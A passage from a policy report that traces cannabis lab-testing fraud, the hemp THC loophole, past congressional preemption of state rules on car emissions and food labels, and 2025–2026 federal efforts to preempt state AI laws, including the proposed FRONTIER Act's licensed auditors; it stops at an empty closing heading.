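Honest differences in method could also explain the gap, because Washington did not require a particular technique. The laboratories that reported the most THC also tended to report the most CBD, a related compound that does not intoxicate. That pattern suggests instruments or procedures that read high for both compounds. But flower with more CBD also sold for more, so the pattern does not rule out deliberate inflation.

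Zoorob (2021), in *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products*, looked for a pattern that differences in method would not easily produce. Nothing in the plant's biology makes 20% THC special, so about as many samples should fall just below that level as just above it. A laboratory whose instruments read high would shift all its results upward without creating a sudden jump at 20%. Zoorob found large jumps, but only at some laboratories:

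| Flower tests | Number of results | Increase in frequency at 20% THC |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, all laboratories, 2017–2020 | 55,523 | 43% |
| Washington, all laboratories, 2014–2017 | 142,847 | 17% |
| Washington's largest laboratory | 39,981 | 1% |
| Two Washington laboratories that the state suspended | 35,170 | 47% |
| Largest laboratory, only growers who used both groups | 21,964 | 2% |
| Suspended laboratories, only growers who used both groups | 29,336 | 52% |

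The increases of 1% and 2% could easily be chance. If growers had caused the jump, by breeding plants to pass 20% or by picking their best buds for testing, it should have appeared at the largest laboratory too. The last two rows are stronger evidence against this, because flower from the same growers showed a jump at one group of laboratories and not at the other. Zoorob acknowledges that the statistics can only suggest manipulation. Growers might, for example, have sent their borderline batches to the suspended laboratories, though that would also be lab shopping.

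The Washington data are also evidence that a laboratory can survive without inflating its results. In the 2018 study, the laboratory with the lowest THC figures was also the largest, and ran about a third of the six laboratories' flower tests. Some growers evidently chose a laboratory for reasons other than high THC results.

More recent tests have also found labels that overstate THC. Oregon's regulator bought 50 samples from licensed shops and had a state laboratory retest them. The private laboratories had reported an average of 24.9% THC, but the state laboratory found 22.5%. THC can break down in storage, but Standiford and colleagues found no link between the size of the gap and the time between tests. In Colorado, *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 samples and found that about 70% were more than 15% weaker than their labels stated.

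THC labels are also often inaccurate in Canada, which has a single national regulator. *Comparative analysis of metals, pesticides, mycotoxins, microbial contaminants and THC potency* reports that 48% of legal flower samples contained over 20% less THC than their labels stated. Storage may account for part of the difference, since THC can fall by up to 17% in a year. Even so, replacing state rules with one national rule would not by itself make labels accurate.

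### Contaminants that laboratories missed

A missed contaminant is more serious than an inflated THC figure because it can make customers ill, not just cause them to overpay. In June 2025 the Massachusetts Cannabis Control Commission (2025) ordered the suspension of Assured Testing Laboratories, which ran about a quarter of the state's tests for yeast and mould. Only 0.05% of its samples had officially failed, one-ninetieth of the industry average.

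Regulators found the reason in the laboratory's own data, which showed 544 samples above the legal limit that it had not reported as failures. It had also reported no yeast or mould in another 7,183 samples where its instruments had detected some, though within the limit. Those 7,183 were 39% of the samples it tested, so it must have tested about 18,400. Reporting the 544 failures would have raised its failure rate to about 3%, much closer to the industry's 4.5%.

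Under its written procedure for suspicious results, Assured told the client, asked for fresh material, tested it and reported the new result instead of the old one. Massachusetts allows a grower to have a failed batch retested, but the laboratory must report the original failure within 72 hours, and a second laboratory must confirm any later pass before the batch is sold.

Assured settled without admitting or denying the findings and accepted two years' probation, according to Talking Joints Memo's *Mass cannabis regulators to lift suspension of testing lab*. The Cannabis Control Commission's *Second Amendment of the Final Order and Stipulated Agreement* (2026) puts the fine at $310,000.

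Other states have had similar trouble. In August 2025 Oklahoma changed about 19,000 samples from passed to failed after inspecting one laboratory, as Brosnan (2025) reported in *OMMA Suspends Greenleaf Labs' License*. In 2021 Michigan recalled nearly 64,000 pounds of marijuana tested by a laboratory called Viridis, though a judge later overturned part of the recall. According to Moody on the Market's *Michigan marijuana testing lab closed after allegations of inflated potency levels*, Viridis thought regulators had targeted it because of its large market share. Bigger laboratories produce bigger recalls, so the size of a recall is a poor measure of how careless the laboratory was.

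In Oregon, one of the 50 retested samples contained nearly ten times the permitted amount of an insecticide. The regulator also worries about pesticides that are not tested for. Oregon requires tests for 59 pesticides, and growers know which ones. The share of batches that failed fell from 3.7% in 2017 to 1.1% in 2024, which could mean that growers use less pesticide or that they have switched to chemicals not on the list.

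### What the remedies have achieved

Jikomes and Zoorob recommended that states require outside accreditation, standardise test methods and send identical samples to several laboratories without revealing where they came from. Accreditation alone is not enough, because Assured had it. An accreditor can check that a laboratory is able to test properly, but the laboratory can still report results that differ from what it found.

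Several states now run reference laboratories to check the private ones. The Maryland Cannabis Administration set one up in 2024, and Missouri began a sampling and testing program the following July, according to the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Missouri Division of Cannabis Regulation announces launch of cannabis sampling and testing* (2025). Oregon's state laboratory found the insecticide, and the state's regulator, the OLCC, had the batch recalled on December 23, 2024. Oregon's laboratory is estimated to cost $1.4 million for 2025–27, far less than the $292 million of marijuana involved in Michigan's recall.

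Federal law makes this remedy harder. Michigan's planned laboratory had to wait for state legislation letting the regulator possess cannabis, according to Michigan News Source. States also cannot easily share a laboratory, because samples would have to cross state lines.

Missouri also requires private laboratories to test one another's leftover samples up to ten times a year, under the Division of Cannabis Regulation's *ILC Variance* (2026). *Peer-review Blinded Assay Test (P-BAT)*, a 2025 proposal, would also hide where each sample came from. A laboratory that inflated THC would then stand out from the others testing the same material. If its results matched theirs but the label was still too high, the more likely explanation would be that someone had picked unusually strong buds for the original test.

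These programs have caught individual failures, but there is little evidence yet on whether they have made test results more accurate overall. They also leave the grower in charge of routine testing. A laboratory that inflates its results is now more likely to be caught, but it still gains customers if it isn't.

Assigning laboratories at random would remove that gain, because a grower could not reward a generous laboratory with more work. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Audit, Compliance, and Random Testing* lets the regulator choose the laboratory for an audit, though not for every ordinary test. There seems to be no good evidence on random assignment in cannabis markets. The case for it is that, under the other remedies, a laboratory that is formally independent of a grower can still depend on that grower for its income.

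### How an intoxicating gummy became hemp

Hemp and marijuana are the same plant, and until 2018 federal law treated both as illegal drugs. The 2018 Farm Bill legalised hemp, mainly so that farmers could grow it for grain and fibre. The United States Code's *§1639o. Definitions* (2018) defines hemp as cannabis, including its extracts and derivatives, with no more than 0.3% delta-9 THC (the common form of THC) by dry weight.

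That limit works reasonably well for a plant. A gram of flower at 0.3% contains only 3 milligrams of THC. But food is much heavier than the drug it carries, and the permitted dose rises with the weight:

| Product at the 0.3% limit | Weight | Delta-9 THC |
|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1 gram | 3 mg |
| Gummy | 4 grams | 12 mg |
| Chocolate bar | 50 grams | 150 mg |

One product that Oregon's regulator bought was just under the 0.3% THC limit. Its certificate listed 2.98 milligrams of THC per gram, or 0.298%, so a 4-gram serving contained 11.92 milligrams. Oregon allows no more than 2 milligrams per serving in hemp products sold to adults. A manufacturer could put more THC in a gummy and stay below 0.3% by adding sugar to increase its weight.

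Companies also used compounds that the definition did not limit. One is THCA, which turns into delta-9 THC when the flower burns. Each gram of THCA yields at most 0.877 grams of THC, so flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 25% THCA can yield up to about 22% of its weight in THC (0.2 + 0.877 × 25), as much as ordinary marijuana. Sellers called it "THCA hemp". The Drug Enforcement Administration replied that THCA counts towards the limit, but sellers kept to their own interpretation.

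Delta-8 THC is a close chemical relative of delta-9 and is generally considered intoxicating. The cannabis plant produces only traces of it, but manufacturers can make it from hemp's CBD using acid. FDA Law Blog's *Changes to "Hemp" Definition Set to Close the Farm Bill Loophole* (2026) explains that only the delta-9 concentration separated hemp from marijuana. Because Congress had set a numerical limit only for delta-9, chemists could work with other compounds.

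Much of what companies sold did not meet even this weak rule. Oregon's state laboratory tested 51 samples of "hemp" flower, and 38 contained more than 0.3% delta-9 THC. Some of those samples may have passed an earlier test and then changed in storage. Standiford and colleagues also suspected that some laboratories were underreporting delta-9 THC to keep hemp sellers as clients, whereas marijuana growers wanted high readings.

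### A national market that states struggled to close

Licensed marijuana companies needed a separate supply in each state, but a hemp company could serve much of the country from one factory. Hemp products were especially popular in states without recreational marijuana. One market research firm estimated 2023 sales of intoxicating hemp products at $2.8 billion.

Food law should have restrained the edible products. Congress left the Food and Drug Administration in charge of hemp products, and the agency has said that food sold across state lines may not contain THC. Companies sold the gummies anyway, so this market depended on weak enforcement as well as a weak definition.

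Some states banned cannabinoids made by chemical conversion, while others allowed them without setting a minimum age. Oregon banned them and capped delta-9 THC at 2 milligrams per serving and 20 per container. In August 2026, Michigan suspended a local hemp processor's license in a case about the 0.3% limit, described in the Michigan Cannabis Regulatory Agency's *Michigan's Cannabis Regulatory Agency Suspends Loud Labs of Michigan Hemp Processor-Handler License* (2026).

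Companies did better in court at defending the federal definition of hemp than at using it against the states. In *AK Futures v. Boyd Street Distro* (2022), a trademark dispute, the federal appeals court for the western states read the definition literally and found that it covered delta-8 THC made from hemp. But in 2025 two other federal appeals courts sided with states that had restricted intoxicating hemp. One refused to block Virginia's limit on total THC (*Northern Virginia Hemp and Agriculture v. Virginia*), and the other lifted an order blocking Arkansas's law (*Bio Gen v. Sanders*). The Farm Bill stops states from interfering with hemp shipments passing through, but it does not require them to allow the sale of every product that meets the federal definition.

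Winning in court did not keep the products out. Oregon's regulator bought 50 edibles from 38 retailers in 11 states, and 37 of them broke Oregon's rules. It deliberately sought some products with converted cannabinoids, so the share of all edibles that break the rules may be lower. Still, sellers in other states were willing to ship products that Oregon prohibits. For 79% of the edibles the regulator bought online, nobody properly checked the buyer's age.

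### Congress rewrites the definition

In November 2025 Congress changed the definition of hemp in a spending law. The new limit covers total THC, including THCA, and other cannabinoids with similar effects, and caps them at 0.4 milligrams per container in finished products. The definition also excludes cannabinoids that the plant cannot produce. The 12-milligram gummy would contain 30 times the cap, and adding sugar to increase its weight would no longer make it legal.

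The new definition will be harder for firms to design around because it targets the dose and the effect rather than the concentration of one compound. It is also less precise, because someone must decide which cannabinoids have "similar effects". The cap is so low that it would ban most hemp products now on sale, including many never meant to intoxicate.

The law gave companies a year to prepare, but Congress then postponed most of its restrictions from November 12 to December 11, 2026. The president signed the delay on September 2 (Hasse 2026, *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban*). According to Angell (2026), *Trump Signs Bill To Delay Hemp THC Product Ban*, lawmakers wanted more time to write regulations instead. The ban on cannabinoids that the plant cannot naturally produce still took effect on November 12.

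In November, Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to regulate hemp products (Cannabis Business Times, *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban*, 2026). On December 1, the wider ban was still due to begin the following week, and hemp farmers from 13 states were asking Congress to stop it and pass national rules instead (Angell, *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban*, 2026).

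## Car emissions and food labels: when Congress overrode the states

State regulation largely survived in payments, insurance and cannabis, so those three histories alone cannot show what leads Congress to override the states. For example, state insurance commissioners coordinated closely and kept their authority, but Congress might have left them alone even without that coordination. Finding out what matters also requires looking at cases where Congress did step in, as it did for car emissions, nutrition labels and labels on genetically modified food.

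### Why firms ask for federal rules

Businesses usually oppose new regulation, but they may prefer one federal rule to many state ones, as Elliott, Ackerman and Millian argued in 1985. According to DeShazo and Freeman's *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), the three traced the first major federal air pollution laws partly to carmakers and coal companies, which wanted uniform federal standards because state laws were becoming stricter and less consistent.

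DeShazo and Freeman call this "defensive preemption". They add that state laws also send environmental groups to Congress, because those groups are not satisfied with rules that cover only part of the country. They say the states have hit the "regulatory sweet spot" when both sides want a federal law at the same time.

An imaginary manufacturer would pay $100 million a year to comply with a federal rule and $30 million a year for each separate state rule. If two states have rules, it pays $60 million and has no reason to want a federal law. If four do, it pays $120 million and would save money under the federal rule, as long as that rule replaces the state ones and bars states from setting stricter ones. Supporters of regulation gain too, because the federal rule also covers the other 46 states.

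Hills (2007) argues in *Against Preemption* that members of Congress tend to avoid divisive issues and leave them to federal agencies. A state law that costs businesses money makes this harder, because the businesses then ask Congress for relief. Hills therefore wants courts to be slow to find that an unclear federal statute preempts state law. Businesses would then have to ask Congress openly to override the states, and their opponents, who rely more on publicity than on congressional procedure, would have a better chance of being heard.

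A rival theory gives the states' own economic interests a larger role. Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argues that heavily industrial states were already reducing their air pollution by 1970 and supported federal minimum standards because these also bound the less developed states competing with them for industry. This may explain federal minimum standards for factories, since companies can choose where to build them. It explains car standards less well, because a car has to meet the rules of the state where it is sold, wherever it was built.

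### Cars: from many possible standards to two

California's health department proposed limits on car exhaust in 1959, but the state did not enforce them until a board had approved at least two devices that could meet them. *Before the Muskie Act*, a chronology on the car history website Ate Up With Motor, reports that the carmakers' association resolved in January 1964 to delay compliance until the 1967 models. In June the board approved four devices, all from companies outside the car industry, and exhaust controls became compulsory for most 1966 models. In August the four main American carmakers announced that they would equip most of their 1966 California cars with exhaust controls after all.

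New York and Colorado had also acted by then, but only on fumes from the crankcase, the lower part of the engine. Those fumes were much cheaper to control than exhaust.

Carmakers at first wanted to keep the issue local, and their representatives argued at a Senate hearing in June 1964 that other places would not need the same controls as California. Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine asked, "how many different automobiles are we going to manufacture, 50?" A year later the industry had changed its position. *Control of Automobile Emissions*, by Kennedy and Weekes, two lawyers for Los Angeles County, quotes a Senate committee's finding that carmakers showed "a willingness to accept legislation which would establish national standards".

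The companies' preferences may have changed less than their options. Van Orden, in *National Emissions Standards Act (1965)*, thinks that the industry preferred a national standard to a patchwork even while it publicly denied that the country needed one. It would presumably have liked no regulation best, but California had ruled that out. But Caterpillar, the leading maker of diesel equipment, favoured state regulation in a letter described in the University of Delaware's account of the bill.

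The House passed the bill by 294 votes to 4, and President Johnson signed it in October 1965. The act required the federal health department to set emission standards for new cars but did not specify what would happen to state standards. The department published its first limits, for 1968 models, in March 1966. They matched California's for all but the smaller engines.

The federal standards did not match California's for long, because California had already adopted stricter limits for 1970 models, including one on nitrogen oxides, which the federal rules did not cover. The National Academies' *Regulation of Emissions from New Mobile Sources* reports that several other states were preparing to follow California by the time Congress held hearings in 1967. Manufacturers now asked for a single national standard. In November 1967 Congress barred states from setting their own emission standards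 for new cars, with one exception.

The exception covered any state that had adopted emission standards, other than those for crankcase fumes, before March 30, 1966. Only California qualified, because the early rules in New York and Colorado dealt with crankcase fumes. California's members of Congress had argued that the state had unusually bad smog and could test new controls for the rest of the country.

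They also fought over the burden of proof. The original wording would have made California show that it needed stricter rules. After what Kennedy and Weekes call a "long and bitter battle", Congress instead required the federal government to let California set its own standards unless federal officials found that the state did not need them or that they were inconsistent with federal requirements on feasibility and cost. California received its first waiver in July 1968.

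A federal appeals court later said that manufacturers had feared 51 standards and asked for one, but got two. Congress has kept the number at two. Since 1977 other states have been able to adopt California's standards, but only if they copy them exactly and give carmakers two years' notice. In 1990 Congress also barred states from doing anything that would force manufacturers to build a "third vehicle".

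The 1977 change gave back some of the power Congress had taken from the states. Currie (1970), in *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, had called the preemption clause "misguided" and urged Congress to repeal it because it severely limited what states could do about an urgent problem. Seven years later, a House committee agreed that the clause was preventing states from protecting public health, but thought that fifty sets of requirements would be too many.

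### Food labels: a strict federal rule and a weak one

In the late 1980s, many states considered bills on nutrition labels. Food manufacturers began to lobby for preemption because they feared having to follow different rules in different states, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025). A company that sold the same cereal nationwide might have needed a different label for each state.

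President George H. W. Bush's administration at first doubted that Congress needed to override the states. State officials worried that federal rules would be weak and that distant federal agencies would not enforce them. Congress responded by writing tough rules and letting states enforce them against companies, but it barred states from writing different rules. The administration then supported the bill, which became the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990.

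Congress handled labels on genetically modified food differently. Vermont passed a law in 2014 that required them, and it took effect in July 2016. Less than a month later, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labelling requirements and replaced them with a much weaker national rule. Companies could, for example, print a code for shoppers to scan instead of stating on the package that the food was genetically modified.

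Vermont was the only state with a law in force requiring labels on genetically modified food. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states did the same, and about half the states had considered bills or ballot measures. Fu and Phillips-Robins therefore think companies worried less about one unusual state than about other states adopting Vermont's rule. Companies also objected to the rule itself. Experts broadly agreed that genetically modified food posed no additional risk, and many thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers.

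| | Car emissions | Nutrition labels | Genetically modified food |
|---|---|---|---|
| State action | California limited exhaust; New York and Colorado limited crankcase fumes; others were preparing rules by 1967 | Numerous states considered bills | Vermont required labels; Connecticut and Maine passed conditional laws |
| What industry wanted | Local control in 1964, one national standard by 1967 | Preemption, once state bills multiplied | Relief from Vermont's rule before it spread |
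| Federal law | 1965 and 1967 | 1990 | 2016 |
| Federal replacement | Limits that at first largely matched California's | Strict national rules | A much weaker disclosure rule |
| What states kept | California's own standards, which others could copy from 1977 | Power to enforce the federal rules | No separate labelling rules |

All three cases support the idea that state laws lead industry to seek federal ones. They also show that companies act before a full patchwork exists, in response to what they expect other states to do. Only California had binding exhaust limits when Congress first legislated on cars, and only Vermont had a labelling law in force in 2016.

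But the theory does not predict how strict the federal rule will be, and a state that provokes Congress into acting can end up with a weaker rule than it had before. Supporters of regulation got tough nutrition labels and a national version of California's car standards, but they lost most of what Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified food had given them. The expert consensus that such food is safe probably weakened their position.

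### What the Carnegie study found

Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at these and other technologies and found three main reasons for preemption. Congress acted to stop conflicting laws from dividing a national industry, as with cars and nutrition labels, or to restrain an outlier state, as with Vermont. It also acted where the federal government had expertise that states could not easily match. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, which few states could afford to copy.

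They support acting against an outlier state only if its rule is seriously flawed as well as unusual, and there is a real prospect that it will become the national standard. They think differences between states justify action only in industries where the savings from a single rule outweigh the benefits of letting each state choose its own.

The study also found that when Congress overrides state law, it typically puts a federal rule in its place. Writing the replacement helps Congress decide which state powers to remove, and it rarely removes all of them. Fu and Phillips-Robins add that the Supreme Court requires Congress to regulate private companies or people, rather than just order states not to legislate. This requirement may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the Court has upheld the 1978 ban on state airline rules even though Congress was deregulating the industry. Congress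 therefore usually supplies a substantive replacement more for political reasons than constitutional ones.

They argue that Congress is most likely to preempt state laws when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears additional state laws more than any single federal rule. Insurers, who were divided over a federal charter, never formed such a coalition.

The best time for this bargain seems to be after conflicting state laws have begun to multiply but before they are deeply entrenched. Companies have little to escape if Congress acts too early, but if it waits too long, they have already paid to comply with state rules and state officials have programs to defend. Congress acted on car emissions at about the right time, although it had to make an exception for California, which already had its own program.

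The study appeared on September 9, 2025, before any state had enacted a frontier AI safety law. It described conflicting rules on model development as plausible but said none existed yet. Most state AI laws dealt with particular uses, such as political advertising and sexual imagery. The study still described model development as the strongest case for federal regulation, because developers sell much the same models across the country, and it suggested starting with transparency rules.

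California, New York and Illinois all enacted such laws within ten months. State laws have begun to multiply, as in the study's account of the best moment to act, but their texts are so similar that conflict between them has grown much less than their number.

The study also warned that preemption might not help innovation. Critics accuse both the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Food and Drug Administration of slowing new technology with heavy rules. If one federal regulator replaces several state regulators, a company may have to wait for that regulator's approval in every state.

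### When Congress had similar reasons and did not act

The Carnegie study has the opposite selection problem from the histories of payments, insurance and cannabis. Its main historical examples are technologies on which Congress acted. A condition present in all these examples might also be present in many cases where Congress did nothing.

In 2007, DeShazo and Freeman thought that state climate policies had created the right conditions for a federal law. Some states had limited greenhouse gas emissions, and both industry and environmental groups wanted a uniform national law. DeShazo and Freeman expected Congress to pass one soon that would cap emissions and let companies trade permits. Congress had still not done so by 2014, when Johnston argued that most states relied heavily on coal or gas for electricity and would have lost out under a national limit. Even when an industry and its critics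 both want a federal law, members of Congress may vote against it because their own states would lose out.

Consumer privacy fits the theory even better, yet Congress has passed no general federal privacy law. California passed a broad privacy law in 2018, and by mid-2022 Virginia, Colorado, Utah and Connecticut had passed their own. Online services have a national market, and technology companies wanted one federal standard. In July 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The bill combined new federal rights for consumers with preemption of many state laws, the kind of bargain that succeeded for nutrition labels, but the full House never voted on it.

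California was again the main obstacle. Its officials objected that the bill would override the state's stronger protections and prevent it from strengthening them later. House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco, shared that concern. Legislators also disagreed about when consumers should be able to sue companies. A second bipartisan proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024 when the same committee cancelled a planned vote. By the end of 2025, about twenty states had general privacy laws, but Congress still had not passed one.

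In 1967 Congress could satisfy California by letting carmakers build one version of a car for that state and another for the rest of the country. A similar exception for privacy would have helped technology companies less, because they might still have had to follow California's rules for a large share of their customers. Differing state privacy laws may also have been easier to comply with than differing car standards, because an online company can give each state's residents different rights, or give everyone the strictest state's rights, without redesigning an engine.

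## Federal attempts to displace state AI laws, 2025 to 2026

When Congress has overridden state laws, it has usually put a federal rule in their place. Its first attempt to override state AI laws, in 2025, offered no replacement, and the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. Later bills have combined preemption with federal safety rules, but none had become law by early December 2026. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has opposed individual state laws in court.

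### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI laws as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law written specifically for AI.

Supporters used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But a budget bill has to deal with federal spending or taxes, so they made the moratorium a condition of new federal broadband grants. A state that accepted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Supporters also cut the period to five years, exempted laws that apply to AI and other technologies alike, and renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause". In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

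Bullock argues that Congress had never displaced so much state law without replacing it. The 1978 airline act also removed state rules without replacing them, but only those on prices, routes and services, which regulators understood well by then. A similar ban in the early years of electricity would have left the federal government to license electricians and respond to blackouts.

On November 20, 2025, Republicans in Congress tried again by adding preemption to the must-pass annual defence bill. That attempt also failed, as Bullock had expected. He thought any later proposal would need to include real federal AI policy to attract the seven Democratic senators needed to overcome a filibuster.

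### What an executive order can do

President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025. The order called for a single national AI policy that would burden companies as little as possible. It created a task force to sue states over their AI laws and sought to discourage those laws by placing conditions on federal funding.

An executive order directs federal agencies but cannot override a state law by itself. An agency can sometimes override one with a regulation, but only if Congress has given it power over the subject. The president can also have the Justice Department challenge a state law in court, where a judge decides whether the law is valid. Agencies may attach conditions to grants only where Congress has left them room, and a state can refuse the money. California's frontier law therefore took effect the next month as planned.

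In the memo creating the U.S. Department of Justice's AI Litigation Task Force, the attorney general objects to "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on start-ups. The concern about start-ups fits the frontier laws poorly, because their heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The attorney general also directs the task force to challenge state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. After the Supreme Court's decision in the California pork case, a state law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike is hard to defeat on that ground.

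*Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that, six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, including chatbots used by children, employers' use of AI and developers' handling of catastrophic risks. Their bills had become narrower, but largely because governors had vetoed or otherwise stopped broader ones they considered too hard on the industry.

### Colorado's AI Act

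The executive order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was meant to prevent discrimination by AI systems. According to the order, the law might force models to give false answers to treat protected groups alike.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. The act exempted AI used to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination. The department argued, among other things, that this exemption authorised unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. A court could have accepted that argument and struck down only the exemption.

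The administration's public argument was broader. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote that models should not have to alter truthful output for the sake of diversity, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The order had also required the Commerce Department to identify other "onerous" state laws for the task force by March 11.

The Colorado case soon paused. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI agreed not to seek an injunction until the state attorney general had finished writing rules. In return, xAI would not face enforcement until the court had ruled on the injunction. Colorado had repealed the law by July, according to Sequeira's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026).

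Federal pressure may have hastened the repeal, but Colorado's leaders already doubted the law. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, expressed reservations when he signed it in 2024. He shared the worry about burdening a growing industry that led other governors to stop broad AI bills. In August 2025, more than three months before Trump's order, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The lawsuit gave the state another reason to abandon it.

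### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota defended its law instead. The law bars websites, software developers and others from letting users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person. It passed the state Senate unanimously, and all but one House member supported it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Companies face penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue.

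xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect, arguing that it restricted free speech. The company said it already prohibited users from making such images of people without their consent. It objected that it could be liable whenever a user got around its safeguards, even if it had not known or intended that result.

On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement in the case arguing that Minnesota's law went further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The department did not take a side on whether the court should block the ban (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Going further than federal law does not invalidate a state law unless Congress has set a ceiling.

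Judge Donovan Frank refused on September 4 to block the ban. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* gives his main reason as xAI's delay of almost three months after the governor signed the law. Frank also found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest weighed "steeply" in the state's favour. Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes him noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing nudified images. Frank did not decide whether xAI was likely to win its free-speech claim.

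On October 2 a federal appeals court put Minnesota's ban on hold while xAI appeals, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring ‘nudified’ photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Courts usually consider a company's chances of winning before they grant such an order, so the order is a good sign for xAI. But it was one sentence long and gave no reasons, so it offers little guidance about other state laws.

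xAI has won temporary relief in both cases, through an agreement with Colorado and a court order against Minnesota. Neither case concerns a frontier safety law or has produced a ruling on how far states may regulate AI. Only a full court decision or Congress could make a lasting change to the states' authority.

### What the White House asked Congress to do

In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal AI law. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the White House wanted Congress to override state laws that placed "undue burdens" on AI. States would be barred from regulating AI development, which the White House considered "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that affects foreign policy and national security. They also could not penalise developers when other people used their models to break the law.

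The White House would have let states enforce general laws against fraud and laws to protect children and consumers, decide where data centres may be built, and set rules for their own use of AI. General child-protection laws could cover AI-generated sexual abuse material. Minnesota defends its ban partly as a response to such material, but the ban might not have qualified because it is written specifically for AI tools.

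The framework opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules. That opposition would have made the bargain harder for supporters of regulation to accept, because states would have given up their power to regulate AI development, and existing federal agencies and industry standards would have had to fill the gap.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a draft bill that would override at least some state laws but also require AI developers to take care to prevent harm and let people sue them. It would also end online platforms' legal protection for what their users post and declare that training AI on copyrighted work without permission is not fair use. On the same day, House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect the states' power to regulate AI. One sponsor, Don Beyer, said the states needed that power until the federal government ensured that AI was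 safe.

### The June draft

In early June two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more detailed bargain. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have created federal safety rules for frontier developers and overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could not "continue in effect" such laws, so the draft clearly applied to existing ones. The override would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it.

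Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. The draft would also have displaced a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

But the text would probably not have displaced the frontier laws entirely. It defined development as what a company does before it deploys a model, such as training it, testing it and deciding whether it is safe to release. It would have displaced state rules on safety testing before release, but states could still have regulated deployment and what follows it. A state could have argued that its rules on transparency reports still applied, because companies publish those reports when they release a model, and that it could still require reports of injuries caused by released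 models.

States might even have kept some power over models that companies use only internally. For most purposes, the draft defined deploying a model as making it available "to a third party", but the preemption section referred only to making it available for use. A state could have argued that, under that section, a company deploys a model as soon as its own staff can use it.

A few days before the draft appeared, Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. Companies that take part must still follow state law.

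### The FRONTIER Act and its licensed auditors

On July 23 three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a narrower bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' threshold of 10^26 computing operations but defines large developers differently. A large developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

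All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce and publish transparency reports. Large developers would also have to publish and follow a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with it. Penalties could reach $1 million per day of violation, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, compared with the states' maximum of $1 million for a first violation.

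The bill would also fix the gap in the state definitions of a critical safety incident by counting theft of a model's weights as one, whether or not anyone was hurt.

Very large developers would need a second kind of auditor, an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. Illinois's auditors check whether a company has followed the rules. The verification organisations would also judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. That judgment is much harder, and reasonable auditors could disagree about it.

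The developer would still choose its own auditor, much as cannabis growers choose their laboratories, so a lenient auditor could attract business. The bill tries to prevent this by requiring auditors to be independent of the AI industry and letting the Under Secretary revoke an auditor's licence if a model it approved turns out to be too dangerous. An auditor could keep its licence by showing that it had warned of the problem and that the developer had failed to fix it. The threat of revocation matters more because the bill would protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

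An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days and, after a formal finding, for renewable periods of 90 days. Anyone who deliberately broke such an order could go to prison for up to ten years. The state laws give no agency a comparable power.

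### Would the state laws survive the FRONTIER Act?

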